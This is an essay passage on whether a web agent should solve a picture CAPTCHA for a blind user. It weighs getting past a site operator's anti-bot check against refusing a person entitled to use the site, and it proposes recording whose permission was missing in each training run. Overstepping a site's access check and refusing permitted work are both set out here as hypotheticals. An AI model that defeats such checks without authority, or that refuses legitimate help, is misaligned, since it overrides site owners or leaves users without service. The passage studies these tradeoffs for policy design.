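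The question is harder when the user is blind and can't solve a picture CAPTCHA, because handing the step back doesn't help. The site's operator wanted to keep programs out, and may never have intended to exclude blind people. The agent can look for an audio version that the user can complete, or help the user contact the site. If neither works, solving the puzzle for the user would defeat the check, but refusing would leave a person who is entitled to use the site unable to enter.

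A penalty for every solved CAPTCHA would train the agent not to solve one even for the blind user. A rule that the user's consent is always enough would let anyone send a program past the check. Developers could leave disputed runs out of training, but the agent would still do something when it met such a case, and its other training would determine what it did.

It would help if developers recorded whose permission was missing in each run, such as the site's, the account holder's or the user's, instead of just labelling the run a violation. They could then change their policy on one kind of case without reviewing all the runs again, and outsiders could see whose interests the policy had put first.
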